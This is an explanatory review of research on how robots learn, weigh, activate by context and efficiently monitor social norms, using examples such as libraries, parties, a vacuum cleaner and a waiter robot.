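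In the human data, 42 percent of people thought talking was permitted in the library, and 100 percent thought it was permitted in the boardroom. Agent 1 ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for the library, which includes the human figure. Agent 2 ended with [0.57, 0.78], because evidence from the boardroom had raised its estimate. Agent 1's interval included the human figure for all ten permissions that had human data, while Agent 2's included it for four.

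Agent 2's interval for talking was also narrower, because it had counted the observations from the doorway for both rooms. It was therefore wrong and more certain than Agent 1. The interval's accuracy depends on the robot recognizing its context, and calculating the interval doesn't correct mistakes about that. There were no data on drinking in the library, so Agent 1 sensibly stayed at [0, 1], while Agent 2 arrived at [0.29, 0.89] from what it had learned about the boardroom.

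These results come from single runs, and the "observations" were people's answers to a direct question. The centre of each interval therefore reflects the share of people who say an action is permitted. If a robot asked thousands of visitors and 42 percent approved of talking, its interval would shrink to a point near 0.42. The robot would have strong evidence that the community is divided, but someone could easily misread the same numbers as doubt about whether a norm exists.

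### Pepper asks for permission

Ayub and Wagner tried the notation on a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper, in *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020). They drove it to ten places at Penn State University: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. Pepper used its camera images to work out whether it knew this kind of room and, if so, which kind it was. It was right in eight of the ten places, and an experimenter supplied the correct label each time. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether actions such as talking loudly, talking quietly or walking were permitted there.

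Pepper learned that it could talk loudly in the kitchen but nowhere else. It became completely certain after one answer, because a "yes" set the interval to [1, 1] and a "no" set it to [0, 0]. If it had started from [0, 1] and given each answer a weight of 0.1, as in the example above, it would have needed many more answers to become nearly certain.

The second set of answers is harder to interpret. The experimenter told Pepper in one library that it could not talk quietly, and in the other that it could. Ayub and Wagner report a new interval of [0, 0.5]. The update rule cannot produce this interval if each answer fully supports what it states. With equal weights, it would give [0.5, 0.5]. The rule would give [0, 0.5] if the "yes" counted as no evidence either way. The reported interval shows that Pepper has become less sure, but it leaves Pepper's belief in the permission at 0 even though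 half the answers supported the permission.

The experimenter based the answers on earlier research into norms, so the study shows that a robot can collect norms by asking, but not that it can discover what a community thinks. Ayub and Wagner did not have Pepper act on what it had learned, and left that to later work.

### Numbers that look alike

In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz proposed putting the norm's type and its demand into one number, in which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. A later chapter, *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), suggests a scale from −1 to +1. The same value can therefore mean very different things:

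| Proposal | What the number measures | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues, 2017 | Support for a stated operator | No support | Full support |
| Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019 | Type and demand together | Prohibited | Prescribed |
| Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020 | Type and demand together | Permitted | Most strongly prescribed |

Suppose one program stores F [0.9, 1] yelling, meaning that yelling is almost certainly forbidden. If a second program ignores the operator and reads the interval on the 2019 scale, it will treat yelling as prescribed, and its norm monitor will report silent readers as violators. In the same way, O [0, 0.3] talking would change from "talking is probably not required" to "talking is prohibited, or nearly so".

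The 2019 proposal also uses prevalence as the interval around the demand, so a robot cannot distinguish a norm that exactly half the community follows from one for which it has hardly any evidence. The 2020 chapter avoids this problem by storing demand and prevalence separately and allowing each its own uncertainty interval. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) likewise keeps evidence of how people evaluate an action separate from evidence of how common it is. For the library, a robot could then record that phone calls are prohibited, that demand is high and well established, and that it has only a rough idea of how many visitors comply.

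### Settling conflicts by the cost of violation

A norm's strength matters most when a robot cannot obey all its norms at once. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give each norm a weight for its importance. The robot may suspend a norm for a time step, but it then incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, where each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before.

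They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner with these norms:

- Keep the rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Don't get damaged (weight 200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

The robot finds broken glass, and a person in the next room has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each time step. Leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot and carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

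In another version, the robot can warn the person, but doing so means interrupting a phone call. Reaching the person takes one step, and there is a 0.8 chance that the call is still going on by then, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass on the floor for good, which breaks the cleaning norm at every step. Because later steps count less, these violations add up to only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96, so the robot chooses this plan.

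This decision is sensible, but it depends on how much later violations count as well as on the weights. If each step counted 0.995 as much as the one before, the same calculation would give 203.98 for the warning, and the robot would damage itself to avoid an untidy floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. Their method also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, and the computation time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

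Another difficulty is that a designer has to choose the weights. Malle's ratings would be a poor substitute, because "forbidden" scores about two and a half times as much as "frowned upon" on his scale. Three time steps of something people frown on would therefore outweigh one step of something they forbid. The vacuum cleaner's weights, by contrast, range from 1 to 40,000.

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz tried to learn the weights by watching how an agent behaves when its norms conflict. The agent moved around a grid of nine cells, trying to spend time in a good cell and stay out of a bad one. The program found weights that reproduced the agent's behaviour exactly in three of four cases, but the weights were often wrong. For example, it recovered 0.668 and 0.332 when the true weights were both 0.5. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so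 a robot that has seen only a few conflicts may resolve a new one differently from the people it learned from. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the method too slow for real systems.

A robot also has to weigh norms against its own task. Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose treating efficiency as one more norm, perhaps a mild prescription with a strength of 0.3, so that the robot can compare being quick with being polite. They would penalize violations but not reward compliance, because a robot could otherwise collect endless rewards for prohibitions it is not breaking.

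These methods ignore how certain the robot is that a norm exists. A designer could multiply each weight by the robot's confidence in the norm, but a strong norm held with 50% confidence would then get the same weight as a norm half as strong held with full confidence. It would make sense for the robot to ask a librarian about the uncertain norm, but it could identify that norm only if it stored certainty separately.

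### What watching people cannot teach

The update rule does not solve the problem that the robot has almost nothing to observe when people obey a prohibition. If it counted every reader who is not on the phone as evidence that calls are forbidden, it would also conclude that the library forbids juggling, yoga and anything else that nobody happens to do there.

Sarathy and colleagues treat a person who is quiet as someone who endorses the norm of being quiet. If a robot similarly treated a loud phone call as an endorsement of loud phone calls, each violation would make it less sure of the norm it was supposed to enforce. A violation shows that prevalence is below 100 percent, but whether it should also lower the robot's certainty depends on how other people react. If several people reading nearby glare at the caller, the robot should become more certain that the norm exists.

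Such reactions also carry information about demand, since people tend to disapprove more openly of more serious violations. But Malle, Bello and Scheutz note that people express disapproval less often in communities where nearly everyone complies, which are where one would most like a robot to learn. Costs and benefits to other people are also informative, but to use them a robot would have to work out what a person wanted and what else that person could have done. In 2019, Malle and his colleagues knew of no algorithm that could use this information.

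In *NormGym* (2026), a test for AI models, a model moves around a grid with other agents and tries to infer the group's norm from the penalties for breaking it. At each step it states its best guess and its confidence. As with a single probability, a middling confidence value could reflect either too little evidence or conflicting evidence. The model also can't learn anything from penalties until someone breaks the norm, which does no harm on a simulated grid.

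Malle, Rosen and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should practise with human teachers before deployment. In their proposed game, the robot describes what it would do in a situation, first in text and later in virtual reality, and people from the community correct it. A teacher might tell a robot nurse that announcing itself matters more than entering a patient's room promptly. The robot would then keep both norms but adjust their strengths. It could hardly have learned which norm matters more by watching nurses who always do both.

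## Activating the norms that fit the context

A robot that has stored hundreds of norms needs to activate the few that apply in its current context. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday example of how people do this. A phone rings in a library. Its owner answers with a whispered "hold on", then takes the call outside in a normal voice. At least three norms were active: answer when someone calls you, don't talk on the phone in a library, and you may whisper there briefly. The ring activated the norm about answering, and the library activated the other two.

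DARPA (2017), the US defence research agency that funded some of this work, described "certain context-specific features of the world" as triggering bundles of norms. That leaves open whether the features trigger the norms directly or people first use the features to identify what kind of place they are in. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil explored a model of each kind.

### Name the context, or respond to its features

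In a context-first model, the robot goes through these steps, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe them:

1. It collects features of the scene and adds what it already knows, such as the time of day and its own role.
2. It works out which context these features make most likely.
3. It loads the norm bundle stored for that context.

In a feature model, it never names a context:

1. It picks out single features, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech.
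2. It activates the norms linked to each feature.
3. It uses all the activated norms together as its bundle.

In an ordinary reading room, the two models give much the same result. The context-first robot sees shelves, desks and people bent over books, concludes that it is in a library, and loads every norm it has stored for libraries, including ones that nothing in view suggests, such as returning books on time. The bookshelves prompt the feature robot to retrieve "keep your voice down", the readers prompt "don't disturb people who are concentrating", and a phone on a desk prompts "don't pick up other people's phones". These make a reasonable set of library norms because shelves, desks and readers usually occur together, a regularity the feature model relies on.

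If the context-first robot picks the wrong label, its whole bundle of norms is wrong. A feature robot that overlooks the phone loses only the norm about phones. But it also activates norms where they don't belong: if bookshelves activate the norm of being quiet, the robot will apply it in bookshops, living rooms and furniture showrooms, where nobody has to be quiet. The feature robot handles norms that hold nearly everywhere better, because it can store "don't pick up other people's phones" once, while the context-first robot needs a copy in almost every bundle.

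### A party in the library

Suppose the library holds its annual party in the reading room, with music, wine and sixty guests talking between the shelves.

A context-first robot that has contexts only for "library" and "party" must choose between them. If it chooses "library", it will count all sixty guests as violators. If it chooses "party", it will accept the talking but lose the norm against putting a wet glass on a book. The designer could add "party in a library" as a separate context, but twenty places and twenty activities give up to 400 combinations, even without including the time of day or people's roles.

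The feature robot keeps the norm about glasses and books. However, the shelves activate a norm that people must be quiet, and the music and wine activate a norm that they may talk. Comparing the strength of the two norms won't help, because silence may well be the stronger one on most days, even though it doesn't apply tonight. The designer could make shelves activate the silence norm only when there is no party, but then the robot has to recognise parties, so the designer is naming contexts again.

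Some evidence suggests that single features of a setting affect whether people follow a norm. In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis describe a 1990 experiment in which Robert Cialdini and his colleagues put handbills in students' mailboxes and watched what the students did with them. Students littered more when handbills already covered the mailroom floor than when it was spotless, and least when the only litter was a nearly finished piece of watermelon. A model that loads the same bundle of norms for every mailroom doesn't predict these differences. A defender of the context-first model could reply that the norm against littering was active throughout and the watermelon only drew attention to it.

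### Letting the two guesses correct each other

Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that guesses about the context and guesses about norms could constrain each other. A few conspicuous objects or people activate some norms. Because most norms belong to few contexts, even a small set of them makes one context much more likely than the others. The robot then looks for further features typical of that context, which support the guess or count against it. It can also use the guess to predict other norms and check whether people follow them.

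At the party, the robot might first guess from the shelves that it is in a library. That guess leads it to expect lowered voices, but it hears loud ones. It looks for signs of a different setting, finds the drinks table, and revises its guess. It could still keep the norm about wet glasses, because the presence of books supports that norm even outside a library.

The proposal has a serious weakness for detecting violations, because loud talking in a library could mean either that someone is breaking a norm or that the robot has misread the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts out 95 percent sure that this is an ordinary day and 5 percent sure that there is a party. On an ordinary day, 5 percent of visitors talk loudly, and at a party 80 percent do. If the first visitor is loud, the odds in favour of an ordinary day fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. If the next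 visitor is loud too, the robot should be 93 percent sure that there is a party.

That calculation treats the two visitors' behavior as independent, which it isn't if they are talking to each other. A robot that makes this mistake will suspend the rule against conversation whenever two friends break it together. The robot needs evidence about the context from sources other than the possible violators, such as the drinks table, a notice on the door or the librarian's calendar.

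### What people think of when they see a scene

Whether norms can identify a context depends on how specific they are to it. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) measured this specificity in two online studies, using photographs of eight scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library.

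The analysis in Study 1 covered answers from 119 people, each of whom saw four of the scenes. A sentence first gave the participant a role, such as farm worker. The participant then had 60 seconds to type answers to a question about the scene. Some people listed what they were supposed to do there, some what they were allowed to do, and some what they were not allowed to do. Two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing.

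| Study 1 | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average agreement on the top ten norms | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top ten norms that belonged to one scene only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |

Agreement here is the share of people who typed a given norm. About 20 people answered each question for each scene, so 27 percent agreement means five or six people. The bottom row covers 80 norms of each type, ten for each scene. Seventy of the prescriptions but only 39 of the prohibitions appeared in just one scene's top ten.

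Malle and colleagues repeated the study with 120 people per norm type and found the same differences. They asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", in case the "not" had slowed people down. They also asked some people just to say what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions overlapped with the top ten associations, so participants in the main study had not just been typing whatever the picture reminded them of.

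People may fail to list a norm that they would recognise at once. In Study 2, participants therefore saw a photograph and judged 14 actions, one at a time, by pressing a key for yes or no. Seven of the actions were local, meaning people had often named them for that scene in Study 1. The other seven came from the lists for other scenes. For example, a participant looking at the boardroom might have to say whether one is supposed to swim there. Of the 360 people recruited, 322 remained after exclusions for incomplete or unusable answers.

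| Study 2 | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to local actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to actions from other scenes | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes" to local actions | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to say "yes" to actions from other scenes | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted local prescriptions about 240 milliseconds faster than prescriptions from other scenes, as one would expect if the photograph had already activated them. But they took about 150 milliseconds longer to respond to local prohibitions than to prohibitions from other scenes. Malle and colleagues had no ready explanation for this reversal. In a replication still under way with new scenes, people were equally slow with both kinds of prohibition, so the researchers suspect that the reversal was a fluke but that local prohibitions really do lack the speed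 advantage found for prescriptions.

Norms also looked less specific to particular scenes in Study 2 than in Study 1. Participants accepted half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes, so a norm that people mention for only one scene often applies in others too. Sarathy and colleagues, who appear to draw on the same data, report that people accepted 43 percent of the permissions from other scenes in the library and 75 percent on the jogging path. A robot that has activated "people may talk here" has therefore learned little about where it is. The eight scenes were also very different from each other, and Malle and colleagues acknowledge that eight places to eat would probably share more norms.

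### Do prohibitions wait for an action?

Malle and colleagues conclude that a scene activates its prescriptions as soon as people see it, whereas a prohibition tends to come to mind only when someone considers the action. This would be efficient, because people use prescriptions to decide what to do next, but most forbidden acts would never occur to them. A beach that doesn't allow nudity needs an explicit ban because some beaches do allow it, but visitors don't need to be reminded that murder is forbidden everywhere.

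One other possible explanation for the results is that many prohibitions in the experiment applied to several scenes. If running is forbidden in both a restaurant and a library, a participant who sees the library and says "yes" to a ban imported from the restaurant is right. The photograph could then have activated that ban as quickly as any local one, so there would be no reason to expect local bans to be faster.

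Malle and colleagues reply with a measure called d′, which shows how well people tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of their general tendency to say yes. A value of 0 means that they can't tell them apart. The average was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions, from which Malle and colleagues infer that people have real difficulty telling local prohibitions from others. But d′ counts every "yes" to an imported action as an error. If an imported prohibition does hold in the library, the correct answer lowers the score. A low score could therefore mean either that participants were confused or that the prohibitions apply widely. A better test would use only prohibitions that hold in one of the scenes and clearly not in the others.

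Ordinary association could also explain the speed advantage for prescriptions. People read in libraries and swim at beaches, so a photograph of a library may make the word "reading" easier to process whatever the question is. People seldom see most forbidden actions in the places where they are forbidden. The replication of Study 1 asked people what comes to mind, but their answers are only partial evidence against this explanation, because the question tested what people type and not how fast they respond to a word.

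The wording of the questions explains less. People took about 100 milliseconds longer to answer questions that used "not allowed" than ones that used "forbidden", but they answered both kinds more slowly than any question about prescriptions or permissions. Thinking about a ban may require an extra mental step, but that would slow people down for local and imported actions alike, so it doesn't explain why the local advantage disappeared. The choice of scenes may matter more. Malle and colleagues note that dangerous places might activate more prohibitions, and a building site probably would.

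The proposal may be useful for robots even if it is wrong about people. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that a robot could plan mainly from the prescriptions of its present context, since these are few and usually safe to pursue. It would look up prohibitions when it considers a particular action, which would also save computation. The same arrangement suits a robot that watches other people. When a visitor lights a cigarette, the robot can look up whether that is prohibited. But a visitor who fails to silence her phone does nothing visible, so the robot will notice only if the prescription to silence phones is already active.

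### The library picture and its replication

Malle and colleagues asked their participants directly about norms, so their studies can't show that a place activates norms in someone who isn't thinking about them. Aarts and Dijksterhuis tried to test this in 2003.

In Aarts and Dijksterhuis's first experiment, 50 undergraduates looked at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards. Another saw the library but expected no visit, and a comparison group saw an empty railway platform and expected to go to the station. The students then had to recognise words on a screen, and faster responses to words about being silent counted as a sign that the norm of silence was active. Aarts and Dijksterhuis report that the library picture activated this norm only in students who expected to go there. They concluded from further experiments, including one about manners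 in exclusive restaurants, that the pictures also changed behaviour, provided that people strongly associated the place with the norm.

If this is right, the bundle of norms a robot activates should depend on its plans as well as its surroundings. Someone who passes the library on the way to the cafeteria has no reason to lower her voice. Likewise, a robot should turn down its loudspeaker before it enters the reading room, but it needn't do so when it is only passing the open door.

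The evidence is shaky, however. Each group had only about 17 students, and the method comes from research on priming, in which a brief cue supposedly changes behaviour without people's awareness. Much of that research has fared badly in replication attempts. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* reports nine experiments that failed to reproduce another of Dijksterhuis's findings, that thinking about professors improves people's test scores. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that large preregistered studies failed to reproduce the field's best-known result, that words about old age make people walk more slowly, and that priming researchers have largely abandoned this line of work.

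Neither failure concerns the library study, whose claim is less surprising because people do learn to be quiet in libraries, whereas they don't learn to answer quiz questions better near professors. But there appears to be no large direct replication of the library study, so a designer shouldn't rely on it for more than the suggestion that goals matter.

### Learning when each norm matters

Neither model explains where the links between contexts and norms come from. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues present CNIRL, an extension of inverse reinforcement learning that learns these links from demonstrations. It infers a separate set of rewards for each norm, rather than a single set overall, and an activation function that determines how much each set counts at a given moment.

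The activation function is a small neural network. It takes the state, which is the agent's position, and the context, which covers everything that affects the norms but not the task. It returns a score for the task and for each norm, and the scores add up to 1. The agent can either follow the rewards with the highest score or add all the rewards, weighted by their scores.

Suppose a robot waiter is heading to the kitchen. Ana wants a drink and Ben, standing next to her, wants to be left alone. The scores might be 0.7 for serving Ana, 0.2 for reaching the kitchen and 0.1 for avoiding Ben. If a spot near both guests is worth 10 points for serving Ana, 1 point for reaching the kitchen and −20 for avoiding Ben, its total value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.2, and the robot approaches. If Ana's score falls to 0.3 and Ben's rises to 0.5, the total is −6.8 and the robot stays away.

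During training, the program adjusts the rewards and the network together to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. Guo and colleagues tried this with a simulated waiter at a cocktail party on a 15-by-15 grid. The waiter had to reach the kitchen, go to the nearest guest who wanted something, and otherwise keep away from guests. It learned from 500 expert demonstrations. Early in training it approached guests whether or not they needed anything, but it eventually matched the expert.

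In a harder simulation, a supply car followed a marathon runner who was faster than the car. When the runner rested at a supply point, the car had four time steps to get there. When the runner passed straight through, the car was supposed to stay away. At the start of training, the car never disturbed the runner, but only because it hadn't learned to approach anyone. As it learned to help, it began to mistake "avoid" for "help" and go to supply points where the runner didn't need it. This error became fairly rare after a few hundred rounds of training. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an alternative method, performed well with five party guests but had trouble with five supply points. CNIRL learned to help there while keeping interruptions relatively rare.

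CNIRL combines elements of both activation models. It doesn't name contexts, but its network processes all the features together. With suitable demonstrations, it could learn that people should be quiet near bookshelves unless there is music and wine. However, nobody could look up this exception, because it would be spread across the network's weights. The scores must also add up to 1, so they measure each norm's relative importance rather than whether it applies. At the library party, "keep glasses off the books" and "greet the guests" both apply in full, but raising the score of one lowers the other.

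Two assumptions make the simulations simpler than real settings. The first is that the program receives the context as an input, so it doesn't have to infer from a face or gesture whether a guest is thirsty. The second is that the agent's actions don't change the context. In a real setting, a waiter who brings a guest a drink ends the guest's need for one, and a robot that starts vacuuming in a reading room changes the conditions for everyone there.

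### From a place label to a refusal

In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) added place recognition and a norm-aware planner to DIARC, which had previously applied the same list of impermissible actions everywhere. The robot could then reject an action in one place and carry it out in another.

The robot scans its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar works in the dark and covers all directions, so people standing around the robot are less likely to block its view than a camera's. A program divides the cloud into small boxes. It has learned which boxes best identify each place, and it outputs a label such as "corridor". DIARC's goal manager passes this label to the planner as the fact in(corridor), along with the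 goal and the actions the robot can perform. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies every norm at every step.

Jackson and colleagues tested a robot in four places on a university campus: a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each, a person told the robot to report who was there, which required it to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture, and then report. A norm forbade taking pictures in the washroom. The planner produced the three-step plan everywhere except in the washroom, where it returned an unsatisfiable core, the smallest set of goals, norms and actions that cannot all hold together. The core showed that taking a picture was incompatible with being in the washroom. A later version could turn this result into an explanation for the person who gave the command.

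Looking ahead matters here because the command itself broke no norm. A robot that checked only its next action would have made the noise and got everyone's attention in the washroom before discovering that it couldn't take the picture.

The test was small. Because of the pandemic, Jackson and colleagues replayed lidar data they had collected earlier, and the robot made plans but did not carry them out. The washroom norm also shows how easily a formula can forbid too much. Under this norm, "the robot has taken a picture" and "the robot is in the washroom" must never both be true. Unless the program clears the record between tasks, a robot that has taken a picture in the corridor is no longer allowed to enter the washroom.

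This design is context-first, but the only context it uses is the place. It would treat the study room the same way whether it held a seminar or a sleeping student. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that other sensors could supply other kinds of context. The planner also receives only the name of the place, with no measure of the recognition program's certainty.

### Describing the scene in words

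In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz considered it out of reach for machines to recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text and can describe who is doing what, have since made this much more practical. *SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024), a robot architecture that deals with norms, combines language models with a model of the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions and with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Fuzzy logic would suit the library party because the robot wouldn't have to choose between the two contexts. It could treat the room as a party to degree 0.8 and a library to degree 0.6.

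A designer could use a vision-language model either to describe the context, so that the robot can look up the relevant norms it has stored, or to list the applicable norms directly. Listing the norms directly is simpler and may give sensible results in scenes nobody planned for. But if the list wrongly includes silencing the guests at a party, a technician can't tell whether the model failed to recognize the party or recognized it and got the norms wrong. A separate description of the context lets the technician distinguish these errors.

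A robot would do better to identify the place, the activity and people's roles separately. If it tries to identify only the place, even a perfectly accurate model may output "a library" and miss a party being held there. Some context also can't be captured by a camera, such as the fact that the library closed an hour ago or that the head librarian has suspended the phone rule for the evening.

### Signs of a misread context, and what to do when unsure

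A robot that has loaded norms that are too strict will usually find out quickly, because its monitor will report violations by nearly everyone while nobody seems to mind. In a library, one loud visitor who makes others turn to look is probably breaking a norm, but if sixty people are loud and the librarian is serving wine, the robot has probably misread the context.

Norms that are too lenient are harder to notice because the monitor has nothing to report. The robot has to rely on other people's reactions, such as visitors frowning at something it considers harmless or telling it to be quiet. Contradictory norms in one bundle and a place label that keeps changing are also warning signs. Labels are especially likely to change in doorways, where one of the simulated agents in the library and boardroom experiment mixed up the norms of the two rooms.

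Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that a robot that works only in a nursing home or a cafeteria will meet a limited number of contexts, so its designers can give it a list of reliable indicators for each. The robot can then search for those indicators instead of examining everything in view. In a library, for example, it could look for a closing-time notice or a drinks table. If it still can't tell whether a goal is appropriate, it can ask. In their example, it says that the goal is not among its duties.

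Until someone answers, the robot can consider every plausible context. Suppose the place recogniser in Jackson and colleagues' robot gave the study room a probability of 0.9 and the washroom 0.1. If the penalty for taking a picture in a washroom is 100, the expected penalty for using the camera is 10. If the penalty for failing to report who is in the room is only 2, the robot should leave the camera off, even though it is probably in the study room. The present design can't make this choice because the planner would receive only the label "study room".

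A robot that is unsure of the context should apply fewer prohibitions to other people than to itself. For its own conduct, it can follow the prohibitions of both the library and the party, as far as they are compatible, and at worst it will be quieter than necessary. If it held everyone else to both sets, it would rebuke people for talking at a party. Before it calls an act a violation, it should check that the act breaks a norm in every context it still considers plausible. Putting a wet glass on a book breaks a norm in both contexts, but loud talking breaks one only in the library, so the robot should find out whether there is a party before it objects to the noise.

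## Detecting violations without checking every norm

The most direct way to build a norm monitor is to compare every event with every stored norm. The work grows with the number of norms, people and events. The problem is worse in planning, because the robot also has to check actions it hasn't taken yet.

### What exhaustive checking costs

Suppose a robot stores 2,000 norms and watches the library party, where each of the sixty guests does something new every second. A monitor that checks every norm against every action makes 2,000 × 60 = 120,000 comparisons a second. An ordinary processor can manage this easily if each comparison only looks up a fact the robot already has, such as whether a phone is ringing. But some norms need more than a lookup. To check whether anyone is disturbing a person who is trying to concentrate, the robot has to examine that person's face and posture. If this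 takes a tenth of a second per guest, checking that one norm for the whole room takes six seconds. *Monitoring norms* (2018), a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, points out that a machine may be able to verify a norm in principle but not in practice, because the computation is too hard.

A planner has more to check than a monitor because it has to consider everything that might happen, not only what has happened. Malle, Bello and Scheutz warn that comparing every possible course of action with all the robot's norms could quickly lead to "computational explosion". If the robot can choose between ten actions at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans, and comparing each plan with 2,000 norms takes two billion comparisons.

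Many planners use a Markov decision process (MDP) to avoid listing plans one by one. An MDP specifies the states the robot could be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each move. Solving it produces a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

Norms make an MDP larger when their status affects what happens next. A driver who has lost his licence for speeding has fewer options than one who hasn't, so the state has to record whether he has lost it. Each yes-or-no variable like this doubles the number of states. If each norm adds one variable, three active norms multiply the states by eight, and twenty multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million. A library robot with 500 positions would have 4,000 states with three norms and more than 500 million with twenty.

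Reducing the number of norms therefore helps a planner much more than a monitor. Going from twenty norms to three cuts a monitor's comparisons by 85 percent, but it cuts the planner's list of states by a factor of 131,072.

### Loading only the active norms

The simplest way to avoid checking every norm is to compare each event only with the norms that hold everywhere and the norm bundle for the current context. The robot loads a new bundle when the context changes.

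Suppose a robot has 20 norms for each of 100 contexts, plus 30 that hold everywhere, for a total of 2,030. Once it knows its context, it compares each event with 50 norms instead of all 2,030. To reduce the risk of relying on the wrong context's norms, it can check those of the three most likely contexts, which takes 90 comparisons.

How much this helps depends on how accurately the robot guesses the context. Suppose the right context is its first guess 80 percent of the time, among its top three guesses 95 percent of the time, and among its top ten 99 percent of the time. Suppose also that 900 of every 1,000 violations break a norm specific to one context, and the other 100 break a norm that holds everywhere.

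| Contexts kept | Comparisons per event | Violations missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 180 |
| 3 | 90 | 45 |
| 10 | 230 | 9 |
| 100 | 2,030 | 0 |

Keeping three contexts instead of one requires 40 more comparisons per event and catches 135 more violations. Going from three to ten requires another 140 comparisons per event but catches only 36 more violations. The losses would be somewhat smaller in practice than in the table, because real contexts share norms, so a robot with the wrong bundle would still have some of the right ones.

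The additional violations are only suspected, though. Most norms in this example belong to a single context, so a robot that reported only acts that break a norm in all three contexts would lose most of what it gained by keeping all three. It does better to treat a match in one context as a reason to look again.

This is also why the bottom row of the table is less attractive than it looks. Nearly everything people do is forbidden somewhere, so a robot that kept considering all hundred contexts would suspect a swimmer at the beach of a violation because swimming is forbidden in a boardroom.

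### Starting from the observed action

A robot can also index its prohibitions by the action each one forbids. When a visitor lights a cigarette, the robot looks up "smoking", finds perhaps six prohibitions, and checks whether any applies in the current context. If 1,200 prohibitions concern 400 different actions, a lookup returns three on average. Adding a thousand norms about other actions would not slow down the lookup for smoking.

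Databases use a similar arrangement to protect their data. Dastani and colleagues describe rules that each have an event, a condition and an action. A rule runs only when its event, a relevant update, occurs. It then tests whether the update might violate a constraint and, if so, notifies the part of the program that manages constraints.

A robot that recognises an action as "whispering into a phone" will miss a rule indexed under "phone calls" unless it also looks up more general descriptions of the action. It can do this if it stores links between specific and general actions, as Olson's calculus does. The index also needs entries for outcomes, because an action such as stacking chairs is usually harmless but breaks a norm if the chairs block a fire exit.

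The method misses failures to act, such as never returning a borrowed book, so the robot still has to load prescriptions in advance.

### Re-examining only what has changed

Even with a small bundle, a simple monitor repeats most of its comparisons. If forty people are in the reading room and fifty norms are active, it makes 2,000 comparisons at every time step, although often only one person has done anything new.

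The Rete algorithm, which the computer scientist Charles Forgy devised in the 1970s, avoids this repetition. He designed it for production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules, and Dastani and colleagues list such systems among the tools that researchers have used to monitor norms. One rule for the library might read: if a person is in the reading room, that person is on a phone call, and the librarian has not suspended the phone rule, then report a violation. The algorithm handles it as follows:

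1. Before the monitor starts, the program turns all its rules into a network of small tests. One test keeps a list of everyone in the reading room, and another keeps a list of everyone on a call. Rules with a condition in common share the test for it.
2. Further tests combine these lists and store the partial matches, such as people who are both in the room and on a call.
3. When a fact changes, the program sends only that fact through the tests that depend on it.
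4. When every condition of a rule is met, the program reports a violation.

If a reader named Ana takes a call, the program adds her to the list of people on calls. It finds her on the stored list of people in the room, confirms that the phone rule is in force, and reports her. It doesn't check the other 39 readers or any rule about food.

Given the same facts and rules, Rete finds exactly the violations that an exhaustive check would find. It uses more memory than that check because it stores all the partial matches. It also saves little time when most of the facts change at once. If the robot recorded everyone's exact position thirty times a second, Rete would constantly have to update the stored matches. A designer can avoid this by having the robot record only which room each person is in.

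Rules that check for a missing fact can report false violations. For example, a rule might report a visitor if the robot has no record that she silenced her phone. Production systems normally treat anything they have no record of as false, so this rule would report every visitor whose phone the robot has never seen.

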